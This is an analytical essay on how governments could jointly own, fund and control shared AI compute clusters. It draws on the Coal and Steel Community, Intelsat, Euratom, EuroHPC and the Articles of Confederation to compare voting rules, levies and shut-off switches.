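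The delay matters because training continues during it. At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If the ministry took three weeks, the run would gain another 7 × 10^25 operations, more than three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An operator that received the order directly could stop within hours. A mistaken stop would cost much less than letting a steelworks' furnaces go cold, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the idle machines would cost $4.8 million a day. Requiring the operator to stop first and appeal afterwards is therefore reasonable.

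A company is also easier to compel than a state, because a court can reach its assets and its managers have less reason to defy an order than a minister who believes that national security is at stake. But its staff live under the host's law. If the host government told them to continue a run that the pool had ordered them to stop, they would have to disobey one or the other, and the host has police to enforce its order. Direct orders would therefore work well against a company acting on its own account but badly against a government that wanted the run to continue, which is the case that a restrictive pool has most reason to fear. A compute pool whose members kept their armed forces would lack the army that Hamilton wanted his federal union to have behind its courts.

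In a confederal pool, each government has the final say on every order. A member that gives this up loses less control if the common body can only order operators to stop. Such an order limits the member's power to use compute, but the member can still refuse a joint run, halt one or take its chips back. An order to start a run would override its power to refuse. A pool could let its common body order operators directly to stop a run, but require it to go through governments to get machines for a joint project.

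The pool could also let a stop order take effect at once and stay in force unless the host government objected publicly within, say, 48 hours. The government would keep its veto but could no longer block an order by doing nothing.

### The Coal and Steel Community

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave a common body direct power over companies while leaving most other government functions, including defence, to the six member states. The body's executive, the High Authority, had nine members with six-year terms and no more than two from any one country. Members could not seek or accept instructions from a government, and governments promised not to try to influence them. Members had to stay out of the coal and steel business during their term and for three years afterwards. Decisions required a majority of the nine, so any winning five had to include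 people of at least three nationalities.

The High Authority could issue decisions, which were binding in every detail; recommendations, which set a binding goal but let the recipient choose the means; and opinions, which were not binding. A decision addressed to a particular firm took effect as soon as the firm received it. A compute pool with the same powers could stop a run by sending the operator a decision, or could send the government a recommendation and let it choose how to comply.

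*European Coal and Steel Community* (Philip, 1951), a report to the Council of Europe's assembly, described the fines for disobedience. A firm that withheld information could be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. A secret cartel could be fined up to 10%, plus up to 20% of its daily turnover for each day it ignored an order to dissolve. The High Authority could also collect a levy on production.

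Fines on this scale might not stop a training run. An operator that rents out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour takes in $4.8 million a day, so a daily penalty of 20% would cost it just under $1 million. A developer that expected to earn billions from the model would pay that for the operator.

Three other institutions limited the High Authority:

- The Council of Ministers, with one minister from each government, had to endorse some decisions by a simple or two-thirds majority. In certain other cases it could resist the High Authority, but only if all six ministers agreed.
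- The Assembly, whose members came from national parliaments or direct elections, could force the whole High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote.
- The Court could annul a decision if the High Authority had exceeded its competence, misused its powers or broken the treaty. Firms and governments could both bring cases, though the judges could not normally reconsider the economic arguments.

The original French plan had no Council. According to Philip, the negotiators added it because decisions about coal and steel could affect a member's whole economy, and national economic decisions could affect coal and steel.

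The voting rule in the Council protected the large producers but left the other members with some influence. An ordinary endorsement needed either four of the six votes, including that of France or West Germany, or three votes including both. One measure of a member's voting power is the share of the 32 possible combinations of the other five members' votes in which its own vote would change the result. By this measure, France and West Germany each had a voting power of 47% (15 of 32), and the other four members each had 22% (7 of 32). Luxembourg had as much power as Italy and nearly half as much as France.

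A compute pool might copy this model because it allows quick orders to firms while protecting small states. However, the High Authority regulated an existing market and did not own the mines. The treaty let it intervene directly in production only when circumstances made this "absolutely necessary". Its independence also helped little when large members strongly disagreed. During the coal glut of 1959, it asked the Council for emergency powers to set production quotas, and the Council refused. An order to stop a national AI project would be at least as contentious as a coal quota.

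### A compute organisation on the same pattern

In an online forum post with no official standing, one author outlines a proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), structured like the Coal and Steel Community. The IOCCR would gather most frontier compute at a few secure sites, starting with existing large data centres, and would supervise all AI research using more than a set amount of compute. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, a parliamentary body could dismiss them, and governments would keep some checks on their decisions.

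The organisation could punish a member by restricting its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases to general computing power. Each heavier penalty would need the support of more members. If the situation became more stable, states would regain control of more machines and the organisation would mainly monitor their use.

A large minority of members could also vote to pause AI development, even against the executive's wishes. The author suggests a threshold of about 30% for a related power, a collective shut-off switch, but accepts that the right figure might be more than half. By contrast, a minority of the Coal and Steel ministers could not overrule the High Authority when it could act without their endorsement.

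A low threshold for stopping work would prevent a group of powerful states from protecting a dangerous project by outvoting everyone else, and it would give small states meaningful power. But at 30%, three members of a ten-member pool with equal votes could stop everyone's work to win concessions in a trade dispute. An outside rival could also slow the pool by winning over only three governments.

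The power to dismiss the IOCCR's executive may be less secure than the equivalent power was in the Coal and Steel Community. The High Authority had no army and ran no mines, so its members could have done little to resist if the Assembly had voted them out. The IOCCR's executive would control most of the world's frontier compute and the best models. The proposal would limit what the executive could do with them and leave states some means of shutting the machines down themselves, but it does not claim that these measures would remove the danger of concentrating so much power.

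### Intelsat's interim and definitive agreements

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave the most votes to the countries that used the network most. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to create it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the founders estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1% of the votes, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. A limit on later members' votes meant the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

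The United States needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen important kinds of decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The European members could delay such a decision, but they could not block it if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported the United States.

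The members took most decisions unanimously, but the voting record alone does not show why. The United States may have made concessions to keep its allies content, or the allies may have seen no point in opposing a country with a majority.

The interim agreements also required a second negotiation, which began in 1969. Under the definitive agreements, in force from 1973, the United States lost its power to decide alone, as it had expected. It could have no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Each country had one vote in a new Assembly. By 1979 the organisation had taken over management from COMSAT, an American company.

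This sequence helped the founders agree quickly. They signed only two years after the US Congress committed the country to a global system, and the satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States got control while the important technical choices were still open. Its allies got a promise of better terms later, which was valuable because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Armed forces could also keep their own satellites outside the system.

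An AI project might not follow the same course. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to trade later influence for control now if it expected its dominance to grow. Its allies would also have reason to hesitate, because a leader that had moved further ahead would be under little pressure to keep its promise. The draft treaty in Forethought's later proposal would require members to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues in another note that people could design better institutions with AGI's help. But if AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, weaker members that had waited until then to bargain would have little leverage.

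### Who decides in "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 Forethought published a proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its author expects many of the details to be wrong but gives enough of them to calculate who would have power. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later.

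Members would invest in proportion to their shares and promise not to train frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, so it could direct them by contract. But Hamilton's objection applies in full to the ban on outside training, because the ban would bind governments, which would have to enforce it on their own companies.

The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, and the last 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that refrain from frontier training. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals would have none. Only countries responsible for more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally,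 each would own just under 1.9% and would qualify for a seat.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could reach alone. By the measure used above for the Coal and Steel Council, every other member would have zero voting power on these decisions, even if it bought another 10% of the shares.

A major decision, such as releasing the model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any such decision, because everyone else together would hold at most 48% of the shares. Any four founders could also block it, since only five would remain. For example, New Zealand, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea could prevent a release while holding about 7.5% of the shares between them.

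The number of votes needed to pass a major decision depends on which shares carry votes. Shares that companies buy do not, and the proposal does not make clear whether the reserved 10% would. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders have equal shares. The last column leaves out the two-thirds requirement for founders because the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits it.

| Shares that vote | Two-thirds of the votes | Support the US needs under the main proposal | Support the US needs under the draft treaty |
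|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only (67) | 44.7 | Five other founders | None |
| Founders, and countries that have bought all 23 for sale (90) | 60 | Five other founders | 8 points from any members |
| All shares (100) | 66.7 | Five other founders and 5.3 points from elsewhere, or all eight founders | 14.7 points from any shareholders |

If all 100 shares count, the nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the required two-thirds. A single founder could then block a decision unless outsiders supported it. If only the founders vote, the United States has 78% of the votes and meets the two-thirds requirement alone, so its only constraint is that five other founders must agree. Its voting power on major decisions is then 36% (93 of 256 combinations), and each other founder's is 14% (35 of 256). The United States would have less than three times the voting power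 of each other founder, despite owning 28 times as many shares.

The requirement for six founders is therefore the allies' main protection. The draft treaty omits it, perhaps by oversight, so the United States could take even major decisions alone if only founders voted. The draft also classes enforcement of the agreement as a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself.

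Forethought justifies these terms by arguing that the United States would probably reject anything weaker, and that its allies would have even less influence if it built AGI alone. Forethought also defends fixed, weighted votes in its note on world government. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain control by adding people, perhaps including digital ones.

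The same note argues that sharing control among several governments protects against dictatorship. If there were a 20% chance that any given leader would try to make the project autocratic, requiring four leaders to agree would reduce the risk to 0.16%, assuming their intentions were independent.

Under the proposed voting rules, that protection covers only major decisions. If only the founders vote, an autocratic major decision would need the support of the American president and at least five of the other eight leaders. The probability of this is about 0.2% on the same assumptions. An ordinary decision needs only the president's support, so the risk remains 20%. The protection therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as major. The list includes the model's basic values and the release of its weights, and the draft treaty adds the choice of developer and changes to the treaty itself.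 Neither version mentions budgets, senior appointments or physical security, which could help a president who wanted to take over the project. The 0.2% estimate also assumes that the leaders choose independently, which they would not do if the United States were putting pressure on all its allies at once.

### Shareholders instead of a treaty body

Governments could also seek influence by buying shares in an AI company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to international projects. People, companies and governments around the world could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one foreign country. Bostrom argues that states already have strong laws and habits that protect property, whereas an institution designed for AGI would be untested. He also doubts that international organisations, which are often slow, could run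 a competitive AI project.

Owning shares would not necessarily bring control. Bostrom illustrates his model with classes of shares that carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. If a founder held 1% of the company's shares, all in the thousand-vote class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founder would have 91% of the votes. The host government could still regulate the company or forbid it to develop a more advanced model. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models in June 2026, a foreign government with 20% of the company's shares could not have used its votes to overturn the order. Bostrom would make expropriation as difficult as possible and spread data centres across several countries, which would give other governments something to seize if the host broke its promises.

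### Unanimity, weighted votes and an independent executive

| Rule | Speed | Protection for small members | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Slow | Strong against actions they oppose, weak when they want action | An outsider can block action by winning over one member |
| Weighted votes | Fast if one member has a majority | Weak unless a number of members must also agree | The largest shareholder can control the pool lawfully |
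| Independent executive | Fast, since a few people decide | Depends on appointments, courts and the council | Governments may control appointments, or the executive may escape control |

Unanimity makes it easiest for a cautious parliament to approve membership, because nobody can outvote its government. But a veto protects a member only if that member prefers what happens when no decision passes. Requiring unanimity to start a joint run lets each member refuse a use of the machines that it dislikes, while requiring it to stop a run lets a single member keep a dangerous one going against the wishes of all the others. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 90% chance of supporting a justified stop. All nine would support it only 39% of the time, whereas at least six would support it 99% of the time.

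Weighted votes appeal to large contributors, who are unlikely to pay for half of a machine in return for a ninth of the control. Small members can reasonably object that a share without voting power is only an investment. Requiring a minimum number of members to agree, as well as a share of the votes, answers much of this objection, but large contributors must then accept that allies with very little money in the project can block them.

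An independent executive can act on technical evidence without waiting for nine cabinets, and its members have less reason to favour their own countries. But voters cannot easily hold it responsible, and formal independence would not protect it from a state that supplied most of its chips.

A pool could use different rules for different decisions. For example, it could require broad agreement to start a run but let the executive halt one for two weeks, after which the run would resume unless a majority of members extended the halt. This would prevent a large member from blocking a halt by delaying a vote, while limiting how long the executive could stop a project on its own. Idling 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, or 1% of the projected price of a leading training run in 2028. Members competing with developers outside the pool would still object,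 since falling two weeks behind could cost them more than the idle chips.

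## Paying for shared machines without a common treasury

A leading cluster may cost about $20 billion in 2028, and the governments sharing the bill would each keep their own treasury. A pool could raise the money in three ways. Its common body could ask each government for a set sum and rely on it to pay. Members could buy shares and receive machine time in proportion, as Intelsat's members invested according to their use of the satellites. Or the common body could charge firms directly.

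### What Congress asked of the states

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress divided its costs among the thirteen states and sent each legislature a request, known as a requisition, for its share. Each state then decided how to tax its citizens. Between 1781 and 1789 the states paid less than half of what Congress asked for.

The usual explanation is free riding. Suppose that every dollar sent to Congress produced three dollars' worth of benefits, divided equally among the thirteen states. The union would gain from each payment, but the state that paid would get back only 23 cents, whatever the others did. A government that counted only its own costs and benefits would never pay. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, used an analysis of public goods to show why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended.

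People at the time described something slightly different from pure free riding. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty, 2009) quotes Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who agreed with Hamilton that states stopped paying when they saw others doing less. Edmund Randolph of Virginia thought that states did not even wait to see what others did. In a remark that opens *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty, 2009), he called the "probable delinquency" of other states the pretext for every refusal. A state of the kind Ellsworth described might have kept paying if it had seen the others pay, whereas a pure free rider would not have.

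Historians disagree about how much free riding explains the states' payment record. In its simplest form, the theory predicts no payments, yet some money arrived. Local benefits may explain some of these payments. Congress meant 40% of the requisition of 1785 for Americans who held government bonds, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*. A state with many bondholders could therefore expect some of its payment to come back to its own citizens.

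Poverty is a rival explanation for the states' failure to pay. New Jersey and Connecticut, which had no major ports and so collected little in import duties, voted to ignore the same requisition. Town meetings in New Hampshire refused because they could not pay. Cain and Dougherty (1999) argue in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but had incentives to withhold them. That may be true of the states as a whole even if some New Hampshire farmers had no cash to pay their taxes.

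Congress tried almost at once to raise money another way. In February 1781 it asked the states for power to collect import duties itself, but the request finally failed in December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). A committee that included Hamilton and James Madison proposed a 5% duty again in 1783. In 1786 Congress considered charging states that paid late 10% a year, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. Amending the Articles required every state to agree, and none of these plans took effect. A late fee would have done little anyway, since a state that ignored the original bill could also ignore the fee. A pool funded at first by requests to its members would have the same difficulty adding a direct charge later if its treaty required unanimity for amendments.

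*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, an article in the journal Economic Affairs, takes the contrary view that Congress's trouble in raising money was a benefit of the system. The power to stop paying does give a member of a compute pool a form of control that needs no special hardware. But this control is crude, because a member that stops paying in protest at one project also withholds money from all the others.

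Free riding would be worst where a pool cannot exclude those who don't pay, as with Macron's proposed open-source model. Machine time is easier to protect because the operator can close a non-payer's account.

### The levy on coal and steel

From the start, the six founders of the Coal and Steel Community let its High Authority tax coal and steel production directly. Articles 49 and 50 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* capped the rate at 1% of the production's average value unless a two-thirds majority in the Council of Ministers approved a higher one. The High Authority could add up to 5% to a firm's bill for each quarter the payment was late.

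The levy began in January 1953 at 0.3% and rose in steps to 0.9% by July. It later fell, and was 0.31% in 1982, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1982 vol 26 cc304-5W*, 1982). Officials set an average value for each product and applied the rate to it, which gave a fixed charge per tonne. In 1982 the charge for a tonne of steel ingots was about half an ecu, the European currency unit of the time. The ECSC High Authority's *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952) required firms to report each establishment's output for the previous month by the twentieth of every month.

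CVCE's *The ECSC levy (1 January 1953 to 31 January 1954)* notes that the levy gave the High Authority its own income, so it no longer depended on government subsidies. It could also borrow on the capital markets and lend to firms. The member states kept running their own tax systems, but their parliaments lost a say in how the High Authority spent the money. A study in the archives of the European Parliament explains that the treaty provided for no budgetary procedure and that the High Authority merely presented an annual report to the Assembly.

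A compute pool could charge for chips when a company imports them, for the capacity a data centre has installed, or for the hours its machines work. Installed capacity is probably the best base for the charge, because inspectors can count chips without seeing what runs on them and owners can't lower the charge by leaving machines idle. But a new chip may do several times the work of an old one, whereas a tonne of steel from 1955 was much like one from 1953. The pool would need to convert chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and update the conversion table often.

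The larger problem is that such a charge would raise little. If the seven planned European gigafactories held 700,000 chips and each chip earned an illustrative $2 an hour all year, their output would be worth $12.3 billion. A 1% levy would bring in $123 million, enough for inspectors and some safety research. A $20 billion cluster paid for over five years would cost $4 billion a year, which would require a 33% levy. The High Authority avoided this problem because its levy did not have to pay for the mines.

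A high rate would also drive business away, because a cloud company, unlike a coal company tied to its seam, can build its next data centre outside the pool. A charge on firms would miss machines that governments own, including military ones, unless the treaty made governments pay it too.

### Machine time for money in EuroHPC

EuroHPC combines contributions from governments with shares in machine time. It has no power to tax. Its members are the European Union, participating states and associations of private firms. The Union will now contribute up to €4.1 billion, provided that the states together at least match it, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). That regulation amended the founding one of 2021, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and added rules for AI gigafactories. Who owns a machine depends on its type:

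| Machine | The Union pays | Others pay | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | Up to 50% of purchase and running costs | Host state or group of states, the rest | EuroHPC |
| Mid-range supercomputer | Up to 35% of purchase and running costs | Host state or group of states, the rest | EuroHPC and the host's authorities |
| Industrial supercomputer | Up to 35% of purchase | Private consortium, the rest | EuroHPC, alone or with the consortium |
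| AI gigafactory | Up to 17% of the computing equipment | States at least match the Union; a private consortium pays the rest and all running costs | EuroHPC owns the Union's part for at least five years |

Funders receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the Union pays 40% of the lifetime cost of a high-end supercomputer, it receives 40% of the hours for users across Europe. The other 60% goes to the host state, or to a group of states that divides the hours by agreement. The host must submit an audit of the hours each January.

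Voting rights also depend partly on financial contributions. For certain decisions about a supercomputer, including when to sell or scrap it, the Union holds half the votes, and the states that helped pay for it divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. A decision needs 75% of all votes, so the Union can always block one, as can any state that paid more than half of the national contributions. If five states paid equally, the Union would need the support of three of them to pass a decision.

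The 2021 rules also cover a member that does not pay its contribution. EuroHPC's director sets a deadline, and if the member misses it, the governing board decides whether to expel it or take other action. The member cannot vote until it pays, and no one else has to cover its contribution. A member can leave with six months' notice, but it still owes what EuroHPC had already approved. These terms suit cautious finance ministries, but they leave open who would pay for a machine already running.

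The 2021 regulation required the supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications", but the amended article omits these words. The omission is relevant to the fear that a civil pool could become a military one. Its practical effect may be small, because the original regulation already allowed the Union to request direct access for its security and defence, but it shows how easily members can widen a pool's purpose by amendment.

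### The gigafactories and their deadlines

The gigafactories give private companies a much larger role. If the Union and the host state each paid the full 17%, together they would receive 34% of the machine time, equal to 34,000 chips in a facility with 100,000. The consortium would sell or use the rest. In exchange for their money, the Commission and the contributing states would also sit on a public board, though they would not run the facility day to day. The consortium would need the board's consent before it changed ownership, altered the facility's strategic purpose or gave access to foreign customers who raised security concerns.

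The public side can either pay for equipment at the start or promise to buy machine time. It would spread payments for machine time over five years, which EuroHPC JU (the Joint Undertaking that runs the partnership) describes as the typical period for writing off such equipment. In either case, it would receive its percentage of the capacity for those five years. A state's promise binds it to pay if EuroHPC selects a project in its territory. States that do not win a site may still buy time at another.

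According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, four projects could receive up to €500 million each from the Union and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, a total of €5 billion that national governments would match. If €5 billion is 17% of the equipment, the seven facilities would cost about €29 billion, close to the advertised €30 billion. But only €1 billion of the Union's money belongs to the first phase, and the rest belongs to a second. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, also gave €1 billion as the amount actually committed.

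In late 2026 EuroHPC was still waiting for bids before it could select sites. It opened the competition on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. Bidders for large contracts often submit in the last days, so the lack of offers is weaker evidence of indifference than it may seem. The delay announced on 5 November is more revealing. EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budgets and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The regulation had called for those commitments before the competition opened, though EuroHPC had allowed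 provisional ones.

The deadline for the larger projects later moved to 30 December, with decisions still due in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Eighteen states had signed up to buy machine time together. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid at the company České Radiokomunikace, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. These governments are willing, share a legal system, and have a common budget to match their own funding, yet they still took months to promise money. A pool that had to collect from ten parliaments every year would probably face worse delays.

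### Two of ten members stop paying

Suppose ten members order a $20 billion cluster that will be useful for five years. The manufacturer delivers all of it at the start and accepts $4 billion at the beginning of each year, $400 million from each member. (The example leaves out interest and running costs.) If two members stop paying after the first year, they leave a gap of $800 million a year, or $3.2 billion over the remaining four years.

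If two of the ten members default and the pool relies on requests for payment, the other eight can each pay $500 million a year, a rise of 25%. That might push out two more, leaving the remaining six to owe $667 million each. Ellsworth described this sequence, which can start with quite a small default. Alternatively, the eight can give up a fifth of the machine, if the manufacturer will take back used chips. The two defaulters also keep using the cluster unless the treaty lets the pool exclude them.

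With shares, the defaulters lose their machine time and the pool can sell it. If buyers paid 60% of the members' price, the pool would recover $480 million a year, and the gap would shrink to $320 million, or $40 million for each of the other eight members. Under EuroHPC's rule, those eight would not have to pay the $40 million, so the loss would fall on the manufacturer, which would foresee it and demand a higher price or a guarantee. But two defaulters that had received a joint model's weights in year one could keep them after losing their machine time, and a pool cannot easily cut off a defaulter that hosts the machine.

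Members could avoid the gap by paying their whole $2 billion in advance. A later default would then affect only running costs, but a member that came to dislike how the pool used the cluster would have no money left to withhold. A deposit of one year's dues is a milder precaution. The two defaulters' deposits would cover the $800 million due in year two and give the pool a year to find new members.

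With a direct charge, the two governments' change of mind matters less because their firms owe the money. If the firms keep paying, there is no gap. If the governments forbid them to pay, and those firms own a fifth of the taxed capacity, the pool is again $800 million short. To make up the shortfall from firms elsewhere, the pool would have to raise the 33% levy to 41%. A 1% levy could build a reserve against default, but at $123 million a year it would take six and a half years to cover one year's gap.

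A sensible pool would probably sell machine time as shares, with a deposit, and fund inspection and safety research through a small levy or fixed dues, because members benefit from that work whether or not they pay for it.

### Why late payment costs more with chips

A $20 billion cluster that is useful for five years loses about $11 million in value a day. A particle accelerator that cost the same and ran for 25 years would lose about $2.2 million a day. If a funding dispute shut both down for a year, the cluster would lose 20% of its working life and the accelerator 4%. Physicists could also get the same measurements a year later, but a model finished a year late would have to compete with better ones.

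A funding delay before the pool has bought anything does less harm in one respect, because newer chips do more work per dollar. A pool that only wanted capacity for medical research might even gain by waiting, but one that wanted to reach the frontier would lose, because the price of a leading cluster is projected to rise by a factor of 1.9 a year. If its $20 billion arrived twelve months late, the money would buy just over half of such a cluster.

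A late fee should at least match the rate at which the chips lose value, about 20% of their price a year. The 10% that Congress considered in 1786 would cover only half of that, while the Coal and Steel Community's maximum of 5% a quarter would roughly cover it. Even the higher fee would deter only a member that meant to pay eventually.

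## How members can keep control of pooled machines

A member that stops paying in protest gives up every project at once, so governments will want more precise ways to control pooled machines. Six methods are available, but most protect only one or two of the four powers (to use, refuse, halt and take back). A member that wants all four would have to combine several methods.

| Device | Powers it mainly protects | How it fails |
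|---|---|---|
| Hosting | All four, for the host | A foreign operator or chip supplier interferes |
| Legal ownership | Take back, on paper | Someone else has the machines |
| Reserved machine time | Use | The operator delivers the hours late or in the wrong form |
| Shut-off switch | Halt | The host blocks the signal, or a member stops work to win concessions |
| Split key | Refuse | Someone copies the weights once they are decrypted |
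| Training spread over national sites | Use and take back, for each site's own machines | The other sites carry on, and each has a copy of the weights |

### Hosting and foreign operators

Since a host has all four powers over the machines on its territory, the simplest arrangement is for every member to host some of the pooled machines. Forethought would put half of its project's compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the eight others had equal shares, the United States could halt half the pool by cutting the power, while Canada, for example, could halt only 6.25%. Canada's share might keep its own services running, but threatening to switch it off would hardly restrain the United States.

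A host also needs authority over the company that runs the building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, based on information published up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the $360 billion in recorded investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%.

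Foreign companies of all nationalities operated about 36% of the projects, representing about 49% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues put the investment share at 53%, but that includes Chinese companies operating inside China. Domestic companies outside China operated projects representing only 11% of the total investment. Another 36% of the investment had no identified operator, so the true domestic share could be much larger.

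An operator's nationality matters because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A government could also order an operator to report on its customers or refuse them service. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some authority over 76% of the world's compute, made up of the 54% on its own soil and 48% of the compute elsewhere. They caution that a legal claim is not the same as control, since the host country can make a competing claim and the company has to decide which government to obey.

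The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and public sources probably miss many Chinese projects. The search method may also have favoured American operators, because the standard search query mentioned partnerships with large companies. Still, a treaty should specify who may operate the machines as well as which countries will host them. Members may find few domestic companies with experience of running the largest sites.

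### Euratom and ownership without possession

The Euratom treaty of 1957 separates owning nuclear material from using it. Article 86 makes the Community the owner of special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 87 gives the states and firms that lawfully hold the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they meet the treaty's other obligations. A power company can therefore burn fuel that belongs to the Community. Under Article 89, the holder also takes the gain or loss if the material's value changes.

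Ownership alone gives the Community little practical control. Its stronger powers come from other articles, which let it inspect civil material, claim first option on new supplies and withdraw material from a firm that breaks the rules. A compute pool could likewise own every chip while members kept using the chips in their own data centres. Legal ownership would help the pool if an operator went bankrupt or tried to sell the machines abroad, but the pool could not remove them from a building without the host's cooperation.

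Forethought's draft treaty would make the project the owner of any model it develops. A member with a copy would hold it without owning it, as holders of Euratom fuel do. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a government that copied a model would still have the original to show them.

Euratom exempts military material from its safeguards only in limited cases. Under Article 84, the safeguards apply whatever the material's intended use, except to defence material that a state is specially processing for defence use or that is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Article 86 limits the Community's ownership to material under safeguards, so the Community does not own exempt material.

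If a compute pool copied both articles, a member could take chips out of common ownership by declaring them military. Chips can switch to military work so quickly that the exemption would in effect let members take them back at will. In a capability pool, the main damage would be lost machine time. If a member withdrew 20,000 of 100,000 chips, the others would lose a fifth of the machine, so the treaty should require notice and compensation.

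In a restrictive pool, the danger from exempt chips depends on how many there are and how large a training run the treaty allows. At 40% efficiency, 20,000 H100s perform about 7 × 10^23 operations a day, so they would pass MAGIC's proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about a day and a half. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27, which the same chips would take about four years to reach. A capped exemption might be tolerable under the higher limit, provided other members could count the exempt chips and lower the cap as chips and algorithms improved.

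### Reserved machine time

A contract for machine time protects a member's power to use the pool, but the number of hours doesn't fully define what the member will receive. A tenth of the yearly capacity of 100,000 chips is 87.6 million chip-hours. The operator could supply that as 10,000 chips all year or as all 100,000 chips for 36.5 days. Either would provide enough computation for about six training runs the size of GPT-4's. A member training a large model would prefer the short block, while one running a service for hospitals would need the 10,000 chips year-round.

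The contract should specify how many chips the member can use at once, when it can use them and who has priority if some break down. It should also require frequent reports of machine hours. EuroHPC's hosts submit an audit of these hours each January, so a member might discover a shortfall almost a year after it began. By then the chips would have lost about a fifth of their value, so an equal number of replacement hours would not fully compensate the member.

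Reserved time gives a member no say over how other members use their shares. A government could receive every hour it paid for while its partners used theirs to build something it considered dangerous.

### How many members should a switch need?

A shut-off switch lets members halt work that has already begun. Forethought wants every founding government to have access to switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States takes full control of the machines after creating AGI. A switch could work for any one government or require several to act together.

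Suppose each of nine members has a 2% chance each year of triggering the switch wrongly, perhaps because of a false alarm or a hacked terminal. If one member is enough to stop the machines, a wrongful stop will occur in about 17% of years (1 − 0.98^9). If three members must act, the figure falls to about 0.06%, provided their mistakes are independent.

A higher threshold also makes a justified stop harder. The table also includes the case of a real emergency in which each member has a 50% chance of being convinced in time.

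| Members needed to stop work | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping work in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 91% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 50% |
| 6 | Under 0.0001% | 25% |

The proposed IOCCR's threshold of about 30% would mean three of nine members, which looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures. With a threshold of more than half, or at least five members, the switch would fail in half of real emergencies.

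The figure of 0.06% is probably too low, because it assumes that governments make mistakes independently. Five of Forethought's nine founding countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already share sensitive information, so one forged report might convince several of them. If there were a 1% chance of such a report each year, and each of the nine had an even chance of believing it, three or more would act on it in about 0.9% of years, fifteen times the figure for independent mistakes. On the other hand, the 0.06% includes mistakes made months apart. If each vote to stop work expired after a day, independent mistakes would almost never coincide.

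Accidental stops are fairly cheap. A two-week halt of 100,000 chips would cost $67 million, but even if any member could use the switch alone, accidental halts would waste only about $11 million a year on average, less than 1% of what the chips could earn. A better reason to require several members to agree to a halt is that one member might be tempted to use the switch to win concessions, a risk the 2% figure does not include.

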